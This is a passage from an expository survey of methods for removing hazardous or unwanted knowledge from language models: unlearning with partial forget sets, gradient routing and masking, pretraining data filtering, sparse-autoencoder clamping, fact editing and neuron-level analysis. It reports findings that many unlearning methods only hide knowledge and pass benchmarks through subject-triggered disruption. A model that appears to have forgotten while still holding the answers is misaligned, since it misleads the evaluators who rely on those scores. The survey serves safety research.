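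Barez and colleagues conclude that developers will have to revise their targets repeatedly as they discover new ways for harmful capabilities to appear. They compare this to reinforcement learning, where designers often have to rewrite a reward after an agent exploits it in an unforeseen way.

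## Can removal work when the list of targets is incomplete?

If developers have to keep revising their targets, as Barez and colleagues expect, their list will always have gaps. How much a gap matters depends on what is missing. Suppose a publisher asks a company to remove the publisher's novels from a model. The forget set might lack half the chapters of one novel, or it might lack a whole novel. An unlearning method could remove the missing chapters by generalising from the rest of the book, but it would have to generalise much further to remove a missing novel.

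### Unlearning with a twentieth of the texts

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested how much of a forget set the usual methods need. They ran RMU and NPO on random samples of 1%, 5% or 10% of the forget texts from WMDP and from MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and the Harry Potter books. The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing would score 25%. The last column averages five random samples.

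| Method and subject | Before unlearning | Whole forget set | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 64.7% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| NPO, biology | 64.7% | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 44.5% | 26.4% | 26.7% |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 44.5% | 31.8% | 32.8% |

The 5% samples worked about as well as the whole set, and MMLU accuracy was never more than 0.8 points lower. With RMU, even a 1% sample was enough. Choosing the sample by any of three more elaborate methods worked little better than choosing it at random.

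RMU normally makes one pass through the forget set, but with only 1% of the texts it needed more than 70 passes. That is nearly as much training as one pass through the full set, so unlearning on these benchmarks seems to need about the usual amount of training but not much variety in the texts.

To explain the result, Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words in each sample most relevant to the target, then ran RMU on those words alone, in their original order, for 300 passes. This produced most of the drop in WMDP accuracy. They conclude that a few high-impact words may drive the effect. They also suspect that the texts in these forget sets are so closely related that one can substitute for another, which would make the benchmarks easier than real removal requests.

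The keyword result fits the evidence that a single term from the forget texts can make an RMU-treated model fail a question it could otherwise answer. If unlearning mostly trains a model to break down when certain words appear, a handful of texts containing those words would be enough. The MUSE results look more like real generalisation, since unlearning samples from the Harry Potter texts also reduced the model's ability to recite passages outside the sample, though those passages share characters, places and an author with the sample.

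Random sampling also tends to keep something from every large topic, but it can miss small ones. If 6 texts in a forget set of 600 cover one topic, a random 5% sample will miss all six about 73% of the time. Pal and colleagues report one score for each subject, and that score would hardly change if the model kept everything it knew about such a small topic. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that unlearning can work despite missing examples, but weak evidence about missing topics. In some tests, models treated with the smaller samples also regained the removed knowledge more easily.

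### A separate part of the network for the target

Another approach prepares for removal while the model is still training. In ordinary training, a program calculates a gradient for each text, which indicates how to change every weight so that the model predicts that text better. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. Where the mask is 1, the text can change the weights as usual, and where it is 0, it can't. For removal, they use this in three steps:

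1. They add extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. They train the model from scratch on all the data, but steer what it learns from words labelled as part of the target towards the extra neurons.
3. They delete the extra neurons and train briefly on text they want to keep, to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues argue that unlabelled material on the same subject as the labelled words also ends up in the extra neurons, an effect they call absorption. Without this effect, it would be simpler to delete the labelled words from the data. Training on the labelled words builds useful features in the extra neurons. When the model later trains on unlabelled text about the subject, those features are active and already help to predict it. This leaves less error to correct, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

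Absorption therefore depends on the reserved neurons taking part when the model reads unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tried passing labelled and unlabelled texts through separate modules. In that design, deleting the target's module removed nothing unless every target text had a label.

They give a harmless example of how far the effect can spread. They trained a model with 303 million weights and confined what it learned from the word "California" to a single dimension of its internal activity. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although none of these had a label. Absorbing "Sacramento" is helpful to someone who wants to remove everything about California, but absorbing "Oregon" probably isn't.

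In a larger test, the target was any children's story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. These stories made up about 20% of the training data. When some of them had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, because the filter left the unlabelled stories in the training data. But the model also got worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text the researchers routed.

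Cloud and colleagues then labelled just 20 words related to virology in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised prediction error more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on WMDP's biology texts (by 1.69). After a little further training, the increase was 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on the biology texts. Leaving the 20 words out of the measurement barely changed the 0.18 figure, so the effect had spread beyond them. However, the spread was within virology, and the remaining increase was small. They call how to choose what to route in practice "an intriguing open problem".

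### When labels are missing or wrong

*Beyond Data Filtering* develops this idea into selective gradient masking, the method described earlier for keeping Wikipedia's biology in designated weights. It allows for uncertainty by sorting the training texts into three groups:

| Group | Weights that the text can change |
|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as the target | Only the reserved weights |
| Confidently labelled as text to keep | Only the other weights, with the reserved ones switched off |
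| Unlabelled | All weights |

To test missing labels, the researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group and measured how much Spanish "leaked" into the weights they would keep:

```
leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much
          / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data

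with 20% of the Spanish unlabelled:  965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.007
```

A filter has a leakage of 1 by this definition, since the model learns from every Spanish story the filter misses. Leakage in the largest model, which has 64 million weights, stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, which is direct evidence of absorption.

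They then added wrong labels by marking some English stories as Spanish. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering did in most of the conditions where the labels missed some of it, with the largest advantage when the labels caught between 40% and 80%. But masking usually left the model's English worse than filtering did, especially when the labels were accurate. A developer with a nearly perfect classifier would therefore gain little from masking and do the most damage to abilities the model should keep.

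Spanish is an easy target because unlabelled Spanish stories look just like labelled ones and have little in common with English. The labels were also missing at random, whereas a topic left off the list would have no labels at all, as if someone had labelled all the Spanish stories but none of the Portuguese ones.

The Wikipedia experiment is a harder test. Each article had only one subject label, so biology in an article about medicine went unlabelled, and this material differed systematically from the labelled articles. The researchers measured each loss as the share of training computation an ordinary model could do without and still match the treated model. For biology, the loss was 99% with masking and 95–96% with the two filters. For medicine, chemistry and earth science, it was 38% with masking, 7% with the narrow filter and 67% with the strict one. For general knowledge, the loss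 was 5% with masking, while the filters improved performance because more of the models' training was on other subjects.

Masking therefore affected some unlabelled biology, but only kinds that were already well represented among the labels. The model had 254 million weights, too few for a useful WMDP score, so the researchers measured prediction error instead.

A successor, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), deals with labels that systematically miss certain kinds of cases, rather than labels with random errors. It uses much larger models, with up to 32 billion weights, and adds the reserved part to a model after its main training. But it targets behaviours learned through reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly test whether removal would also extend to an unlisted area of knowledge.

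### Filtering the data before training

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave the relevant documents out of its training data. This requires deciding whether to include each document, and a large collection contains hundreds of millions of them.

O'Brien and colleagues made these decisions with a word list and a classifier. They had a Llama model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers in WMDP's biology forget set, then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers were in papers from that forget set. This left 6,178 terms, and the word list flags any document that contains at least two of them.

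The classifier can then review the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles. This helps the classifier recognise a known topic in an unfamiliar format, but it doesn't add new topics.

On a test set of labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The 98% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the test's web pages came from those the word list had already flagged, so a hazardous page without any listed words could not have been included. The hazardous papers came from the same WMDP collection as the list.

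The word list alone removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training data and 9.4% from a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. When the classifier reviewed the second set, the share removed fell to 5%. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered data. With the word list alone, accuracy on the version of WMDP's biology questions without answer choices fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing. The average over four general tests fell from 56.1% to 55.5% with the word list alone, but rose to 57.9% when the classifier was added.

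The filter worked well on the topics it was built from. O'Brien and colleagues accept that it is difficult to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge, but write "We do not confront this challenge here".

Anthropic's filtering experiment started from a written policy instead. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of detecting harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a small language model trained on labelled examples and a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a "constitution" describing what counted as harmful. The researchers also tried a list of names that called for extra caution.

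They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude write some, answering WMDP questions to produce harmful documents and ordinary science questions to produce harmless ones. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of documents it flags that are actually harmful. Claude with the constitution scored 0.96 out of 1, and the small trained classifier scored 0.94.

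The ranking changed on real training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on everything, so Chen and colleagues used it only to recheck documents the small classifier had flagged. This combination slightly increased the trained model's score on the harmful questions, whereas the small classifier alone reduced it. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference.

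With the small classifier alone, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, measured from the 25% that guessing would score:

```
(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33
```

The model showed no significant loss of other abilities at that setting. But it kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing, so either the filter missed a good deal of harmful material or the model learned some of the answers from harmless documents.

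A model can learn something from even a short passage in an otherwise irrelevant document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens from the training data, trying to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at predicting medical text than an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on biology questions.

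Rathi and Radford found that poor labels made filtering less effective, but that a developer could partly compensate by removing more text, given enough training computation. Filtering also became more effective as their models grew. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites less encouraging research on scale, in which the number of deliberately planted texts needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because planted texts are designed to have an effect, unlike stray sentences about medicine. But 1.8 billion weights is small by current standards, so Rathi and Radford's trend may not continue in larger models.

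The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A broad area gives a classifier more shared vocabulary to recognise, so each missing example matters less.

### Filters in released models

Most leading developers use some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. But in 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering harmful content gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. O'Brien has also said that developers of open models publish little about their filtering.

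The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is a more recent example. Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from its training data, but left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for future work. So a model may have had "safety filtering" without anyone trying to remove the kind of knowledge WMDP covers.

### A topic missing from the list

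The approaches differ in how well they work when examples are missing. RMU and NPO still worked without 95% of the forget texts on benchmarks whose texts have much in common. Gradient masking still worked when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Filtering is more sensitive to missing examples because the model trains on whatever the filter misses, although a developer can make the filter stricter and accept the loss of more useful text.

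None of them is reliable for a topic that is missing altogether. O'Brien and colleagues' word list comes from biology papers, so it would miss documents about hazards in other fields unless they used the same terms. Chen and colleagues' constitution could cover more, because a written description doesn't need an example of everything it prohibits. But a classifier still has to apply it to unfamiliar documents, and the failure of their two-step filter suggests this is difficult.

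RMU and gradient routing can remove knowledge of an unlisted topic if it closely resembles a listed one. For the same reason, they also damage harmless knowledge, as RMU did with introductory virology. Neither method can distinguish an unlisted hazard from harmless knowledge that someone forgot to protect. If the publisher left some books off its list, the model might still lose a sequel to a listed novel but would probably keep a cookbook.

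## Can interpretability find where a named concept is held in a model?

All the approaches so far identify a target by collecting or labelling texts about it. Interpretability researchers study how a model computes its outputs, and some hope to find the target inside the model instead. If all of a model's information about Harry Potter were stored in one identifiable place, a company could edit or remove it there without collecting texts about every character and spell.

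A model's internal activity is hard to read directly. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers (2,048 in a small Llama model), and most of these numbers don't seem to stand for anything individually. The usual explanation is that a model represents a concept as a direction, a particular combination of many numbers. Researchers call a direction that appears to stand for one concept a feature.

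### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features out of many. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, use the standard version:

```
z    = ReLU(W_enc · h + b)      the strength of each feature, mostly zeros
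ĥ    = W_dec · z                the activity, rebuilt from those features
loss = average of [ ‖h − ĥ‖²  +  λ · (z1 + z2 + ... + zD) ]
```

h is the model's activity at one layer. W_enc, W_dec and b are the numbers that the autoencoder learns. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. D is the number of features, or dictionary size. For GPT-2 Small, whose layers produce 768 numbers, Hatua and colleagues tried dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features.

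The reconstruction term, ‖h − ĥ‖², is small when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. The sparsity term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength. If λ is 0.1, switching on one more feature at a strength of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the loss. Training would tend to keep that feature on if it reduced the reconstruction error by 0.2, but turn it off if it reduced the error by only 0.01. A larger λ therefore gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

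Training produces directions that are useful for reconstructing the model's activations. The loss doesn't refer to human concepts, so someone has to work out afterwards what each direction represents.

### Giving a feature a name

To name a feature, people read the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often use a language model for this. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, shows a feature from a small Gemma model with the label "words related to safety and security", which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote.

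A feature's label summarises some examples, and the feature may behave differently on other texts. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature that fires on passages about natural selection and fitness in WMDP's biology data. In ordinary web text, it fires on words about adaptation, survival and advantages, at most about a quarter as strongly. Someone who saw only the web examples might not realise that the feature had much to do with biology.

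### Choosing which features to suppress

Farrell and colleagues were the first to test sparse autoencoders on removing WMDP's biology knowledge. Their procedure doesn't use labels at all:

1. Run the model on a forget set (WMDP's biology papers) and a retain set (WikiText), and record how often each feature fires on each.
2. Discard every feature that fires on the retain set more often than a threshold, such as 0.01, or 1% of the time.
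3. Rank the remaining features by how often they fire on the forget set, and select the top 10, 20 or 50.
4. While the model is running, set a selected feature to a fixed negative value whenever it fires. This is called clamping.

Here is how the selection might work for a Harry Potter novel, with invented figures:

| Feature | Fires on the novel | Fires on Wikipedia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quidditch | 2% | 0.001% | Selected |
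| Schools | 3% | 1.5% | Discarded |
| Spoken dialogue | 20% | 0.5% | Selected, and ranked first |

The dialogue feature is unrelated to wizards, but it passes because Wikipedia contains little dialogue. RMU has the same weakness when its retain set is WikiText.

Ranking features by how they fire on the forget set also misses concepts that the forget set leaves out. Suppose it contains only the first four Harry Potter books. Luna Lovegood first appears in the fifth, so a feature for her would never fire on the forget set and would rank last, even if the sparse autoencoder had isolated it perfectly. Someone could find the feature by searching the labels for her name, but only if they knew to look for her.

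### The first test on hazardous biology

Farrell and colleagues used two Gemma models with about 2 billion weights each. To be confident that a model knew an answer before they tried to remove it, they kept only questions the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For the older model, that left 172 of the 1,273 biology questions.

They first tried suppressing only the natural-selection feature and tested the older model on one related multiple-choice question. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference: the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. When they clamped the feature to about −20, the model became just as confident in a wrong answer. Clamping therefore pushed the model's activity in the opposite direction instead of only switching the concept off. It also worked for only 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer options.

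By clamping 10 to 20 features, the researchers could make the newer Gemma model fail a large share of the biology questions. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping damaged the model's prediction of web text less than RMU did, but it did more damage to the model's answers on history, geography, computer science and ageing. They concluded that for this approach to succeed, either the training of sparse autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to change substantially.

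The researchers also tested whether the features' meanings mattered. They intervened when the selected features activated, but clamped randomly chosen features instead. This removed much less knowledge than clamping the selected features in the newer model, but worked equally well in the older one. In the older model, the selected features may have served mainly to detect the subject, after which any large disturbance would produce wrong answers.

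### Results since 2024

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, made the clamping more selective. They noticed that features are often very slightly active, which had triggered Farrell and colleagues' intervention too easily, so they clamped a feature only when its activation passed a small threshold. They also chose features by comparing WMDP's hazardous biology papers with its general biology papers instead of WikiText, and lowered the cut-off on the retain set to 0.0001, so a feature common to all biology would not be selected.

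In another version, when a selected feature fires, the method instead clamps a different feature that GPT-4o had labelled as related to refusing requests. The table shows the best result for each method on Gemma 2 2B. The combined score multiplies the share of above-chance accuracy that the model kept on general questions by the share it lost on the biology questions.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology | General questions | Combined score |
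|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.81 |
| Clamping the selected features | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.80 |
| Clamping the "refusal" feature | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.82 |

The combined scores are too close to show that any of the three methods is better. The "refusal" version removed the most but also did the most damage to general knowledge. Its success is odd because giving a refusal feature a negative value should make the model less likely to refuse. In a small separate test, the treated model produced gibberish, which suggests that the method disrupts the model rather than making it refuse.

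Both studies measured side effects using general questions about history, geography, ageing and computer science. These subjects are far from the target, so the results don't show whether clamping spares introductory virology, where RMU does some of its worst damage.

A single person or book is a harder target than a whole field. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that the reconstruction term itself is part of the reason. Under simplifying assumptions, they write it as a sum over concepts:

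```
reconstruction error = Σ E_j · (1 − C_j)
```

E_j is how much of the activity's variation comes from concept j, and C_j is the share of that variation the features capture. In one layer of a Qwen model, activity varied about 329 times as much along the main background directions as along the main directions that remained in the forget texts after removing the background. If the target's E is 1 and the background's is 329, capturing an extra 1% of the background reduces the error by 3.29, while capturing the entire target reduces it by 1. Training therefore provides little incentive to learn a separate feature for the target.

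Their method, SCALPEL, adds a term to the loss to correct this. For each author in TOFU, they generated many versions of the same facts, including biographies, paraphrases and translations into other languages and back. The term rewards features that respond similarly to all versions of one author and differently to other texts. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the five most selective features for an author were on average 1.9 times as active on that author as on the background, compared with 24.5 times with SCALPEL.

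On three models with 1 to 2 billion weights, SCALPEL was much better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder at removing knowledge about authors without losing other knowledge, and it was competitive with RMU. But it needs more information about the target than Farrell and colleagues' procedure does. Someone has to supply texts about each author, and the generated versions of those texts must preserve the names, dates and titles. This makes it suitable for a privacy request but less suitable for a vaguely defined hazard.

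A larger dictionary can also help. Hatua and colleagues measured how much suppression increased a model's prediction error on a TOFU author, then divided that by the increase on the authors it should keep. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, this ratio rose from 3.08 to 6.06 on a 1-billion-weight Llama model and from 1.08 to 5.52 on GPT-2 Large, but fell slightly on GPT-2 Small, from 2.34 to 2.03. In the larger models, the forget and retain texts shared fewer active features as the dictionary grew, which probably explains the improvement. A high ratio doesn't show that the model forgot much, because a very weak intervention can also be selective.

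Hatua and colleagues found that the best layer for suppression varied between models, with no pattern they could identify. A developer would have to search for it in each model.

These methods filter the model's activity while it runs and leave its weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still in the model. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that the approach only makes sense for models whose weights stay private.

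Some leading developers have become less interested in decomposing models into features. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activity. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The test covered only detection, but removal by clamping depends on detecting the target first. Anthropic's interpretability team once focused on breaking models down completely into interpretable parts. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because of the growing need to investigate real cases of misbehaviour by models.

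### Does finding a fact help anyone change it?

Researchers who edit facts have debated a similar question since 2023. The creators of ROME chose which layers to edit with causal tracing, which works like this:

1. Give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
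3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

The layers that restore the most probability appear to carry the fact, so they seem the obvious layers to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023). They edited each fact at several layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that layer.

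Tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits were slightly less successful where tracing found more of the fact (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. This may be partly because ROME worked so well at nearly every layer that there were few failures to predict.

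Tracing was still of little use when Hase and colleagues tried to erase a fact by making the true answer less likely, instead of inserting a new one, even though knowing where a fact is stored seems more important when the aim is to destroy it. Across all the kinds of edit and editing methods they tried, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that a change in one layer can override information gathered in other layers. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the editor changed the weights.

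Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree about causal tracing but think it measures the wrong thing. They say a model recalls a fact in stages. Given an athlete's name, some layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the model's internal activity, and later components extract it and turn it into the next word. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to find the extraction stage. If an editor changes only that stage, the model still looks up the old sport and may give it when asked in another format.

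The researchers looked for the lookup stage by training simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activity at each layer. The layers where accuracy rose sharply were presumably adding that information. The researchers then updated only those layers in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, to change which sport the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes.

On multiple-choice questions, a format the edits had not used, these models gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in other places. In a test of how well the edits lasted, they regained about 20% of the old facts, while models whose edits were guided by causal tracing regained as much as 63%. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity also detected less trace of the original sport.

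The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether an edit worked on the original prompt, and edits almost anywhere in the model can do that. Guo and colleagues found the biggest differences when they changed the question format, so choosing a good location may matter more for how thorough an edit is than for whether it works on the original prompt.

But the athletes were an unusually convenient case because they all played one of three sports, which made the classifiers possible. For more varied facts, the researchers had to trace how information moved between parts of the model. The advantage of editing the lookup layers also shrank with a broader target. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, editing those layers was only slightly better than editing elsewhere. A field such as virology is much broader than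 that and has no short list of possible answers.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because individual neurons seemed a poor guide to a model's concepts. A neuron here is a unit in a model's MLP, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. It computes a single number and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, to the model's activity. Researchers had found that one neuron often fires on several apparently unrelated subjects.

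Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that researchers can describe a model's computations as sparsely with its neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If so, they may not need to train an autoencoder before looking for a concept in the model.

In November, the interpretability company Goodfire made a broader case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model than those in the sparse autoencoder tests above. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations each time it ran raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence seems to come from the few occasions when it fires strongly. On those occasions, most neurons had either one role or one that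 mattered far more than the others.

AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test for the purpose of removal, because a description such as "medicine" might pass it without helping anyone separate hazardous virology from introductory virology. In a harder test, predicting a neuron's activity token by token reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed after removing the neuron.

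In the bolder companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and modern models, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as "one thing".

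That last question matters when choosing a target, because a neuron that responds to the whole Harry Potter series represents a single concept by most standards but is too broad for a request about one character.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts on different occasions. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about software with "John" in its name. An automated description of what makes this neuron fire doesn't mention John.

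Suppressing the John neuron to remove the fact about the Gospel could therefore also affect what the model knows about the software. It might not remove the fact, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Those neurons generally represent related concepts, so people can understand how the model recalls the fact even though it isn't stored in one place.

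### Neurons as detectors, and as a check on unlearning

In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They selected neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, using each neuron's automated description, the passages that activated it most strongly, and a readout of what it adds to the output. This method needs no labelled examples, so a safety team could start from a description of a concept instead of a forget set.

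The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A team with good labels would therefore probably still train a classifier, but neurons could work better than a word search if the team has only a name for the concept. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. The experiments with clamping show that removing a concept is harder than detecting text about it.

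Shone and Dunlap also examined publicly released models that other researchers had treated to remove WMDP's cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that this part of the study covered 23 models. Some scored close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing, when they had to choose a letter. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct one first for most of the questions they had been able to answer before unlearning.

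The remaining nine models didn't meet that standard. Unlearning may have removed more of their knowledge, but a low ranking for the right answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The neurons also provide some evidence of how knowledge is hidden. In some of the models, text about cybersecurity seems to act as a trigger that disrupts the model's computations, and 凤凰网 reports that the methods with the most convincing scores on the usual test worked this way. In those models, the unlearning method detected the subject well enough to lower the score but left the answers in the model.

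## Can automated discovery find dangerous knowledge that nobody listed?

Most of the searches described so far looked inside a model for something a person had already named, such as a novel, an athlete's sport or a field of biology. Finding where a model holds a listed concept is a different task from discovering that it holds one nobody listed. A search for a list of Harry Potter characters would miss Luna Lovegood if she weren't on it, and a safety team's list could omit a serious hazard in the same way.

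### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activity as a few active features out of many, have often performed worse than simpler tools. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that this is because researchers mostly tested them on concepts chosen in advance. They think the tools are much better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified.

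Peng and colleagues' evidence against using autoencoders for known concepts comes mainly from two large evaluations. In one, which used 113 tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activity directly. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, several simpler methods detected the concepts better than autoencoders did, and prompting or further training was better at making a model write about a chosen concept. They also count Farrell and colleagues' attempt to remove hazardous biology knowledge as a negative result.

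They think the detection results are unsurprising, because an autoencoder only approximates the model's activity and so loses some information. Someone who already knows the concept can avoid that loss by working with the original activity.

Their main positive example comes from a project on what makes people click on news headlines, which Movva also worked on. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic modelling or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, researchers looked inside a model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. After the first line, which ended in "grab it", they found an active feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the second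 line. They hadn't specified that concept beforehand, and further experiments confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

An unreliable feature also does less harm in discovery than in detection. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label the headlines by hand and check, without using the autoencoder again. But a feature used to detect headlines about protests works badly if it misses half of them.

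Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand, even if it is familiar once found. A hazard that experts would recognise but forgot to list fits this definition. But the headline project used a record of clicks to identify which features mattered, and a safety team has no such record of danger. It could label some texts as dangerous and look for features that predict the labels, but the labels would come from hazards it had already thought of.

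### Listing the topics a model refuses

Other researchers have tried to list what a model contains or does by questioning it. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for every topic that a model refuses to discuss. Their crawler gets the model to name sensitive topics, then uses those topics to prompt for more. It removes duplicates and tests whether the model refuses requests about each remaining topic at least half the time.

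In a test on Tulu 3, an open model whose safety training data is public and covers 36 topics, the crawler found 30 of the topics (83%) within 1,000 prompts. (The paper's abstract gives 31, but its results by category add up to 30.) Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 and took fewer prompts. Both methods found all 16 topics in categories such as privacy, misinformation and malicious uses. The six topics that both missed were about the form or tone of a request, such as "share a dream" and "ask for recommendations".

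The crawler was more useful on a model whose restrictions weren't public. On a version of DeepSeek-R1, it found refusals on Chinese political topics that direct questioning had missed. The company Perplexity had retrained a model to remove this censorship, and found none when it tested the model with a fixed set of questions. But the crawler found that a compressed version still refused ten groups of such topics, although the uncompressed version refused none of them. Perplexity's public service was running the compressed version until the company fixed the problem in April 2025.

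This is good evidence that an open-ended search can find something a fixed test misses. But the topics a model refuses to discuss aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. Models refuse many requests because developers trained them to, so a model may freely answer questions about a hazard that nobody thought of. Rager and colleagues also note that their method can't tell whether a refusal comes from deliberate training or from the model generalising by accident.

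### Listing the tasks a model can do

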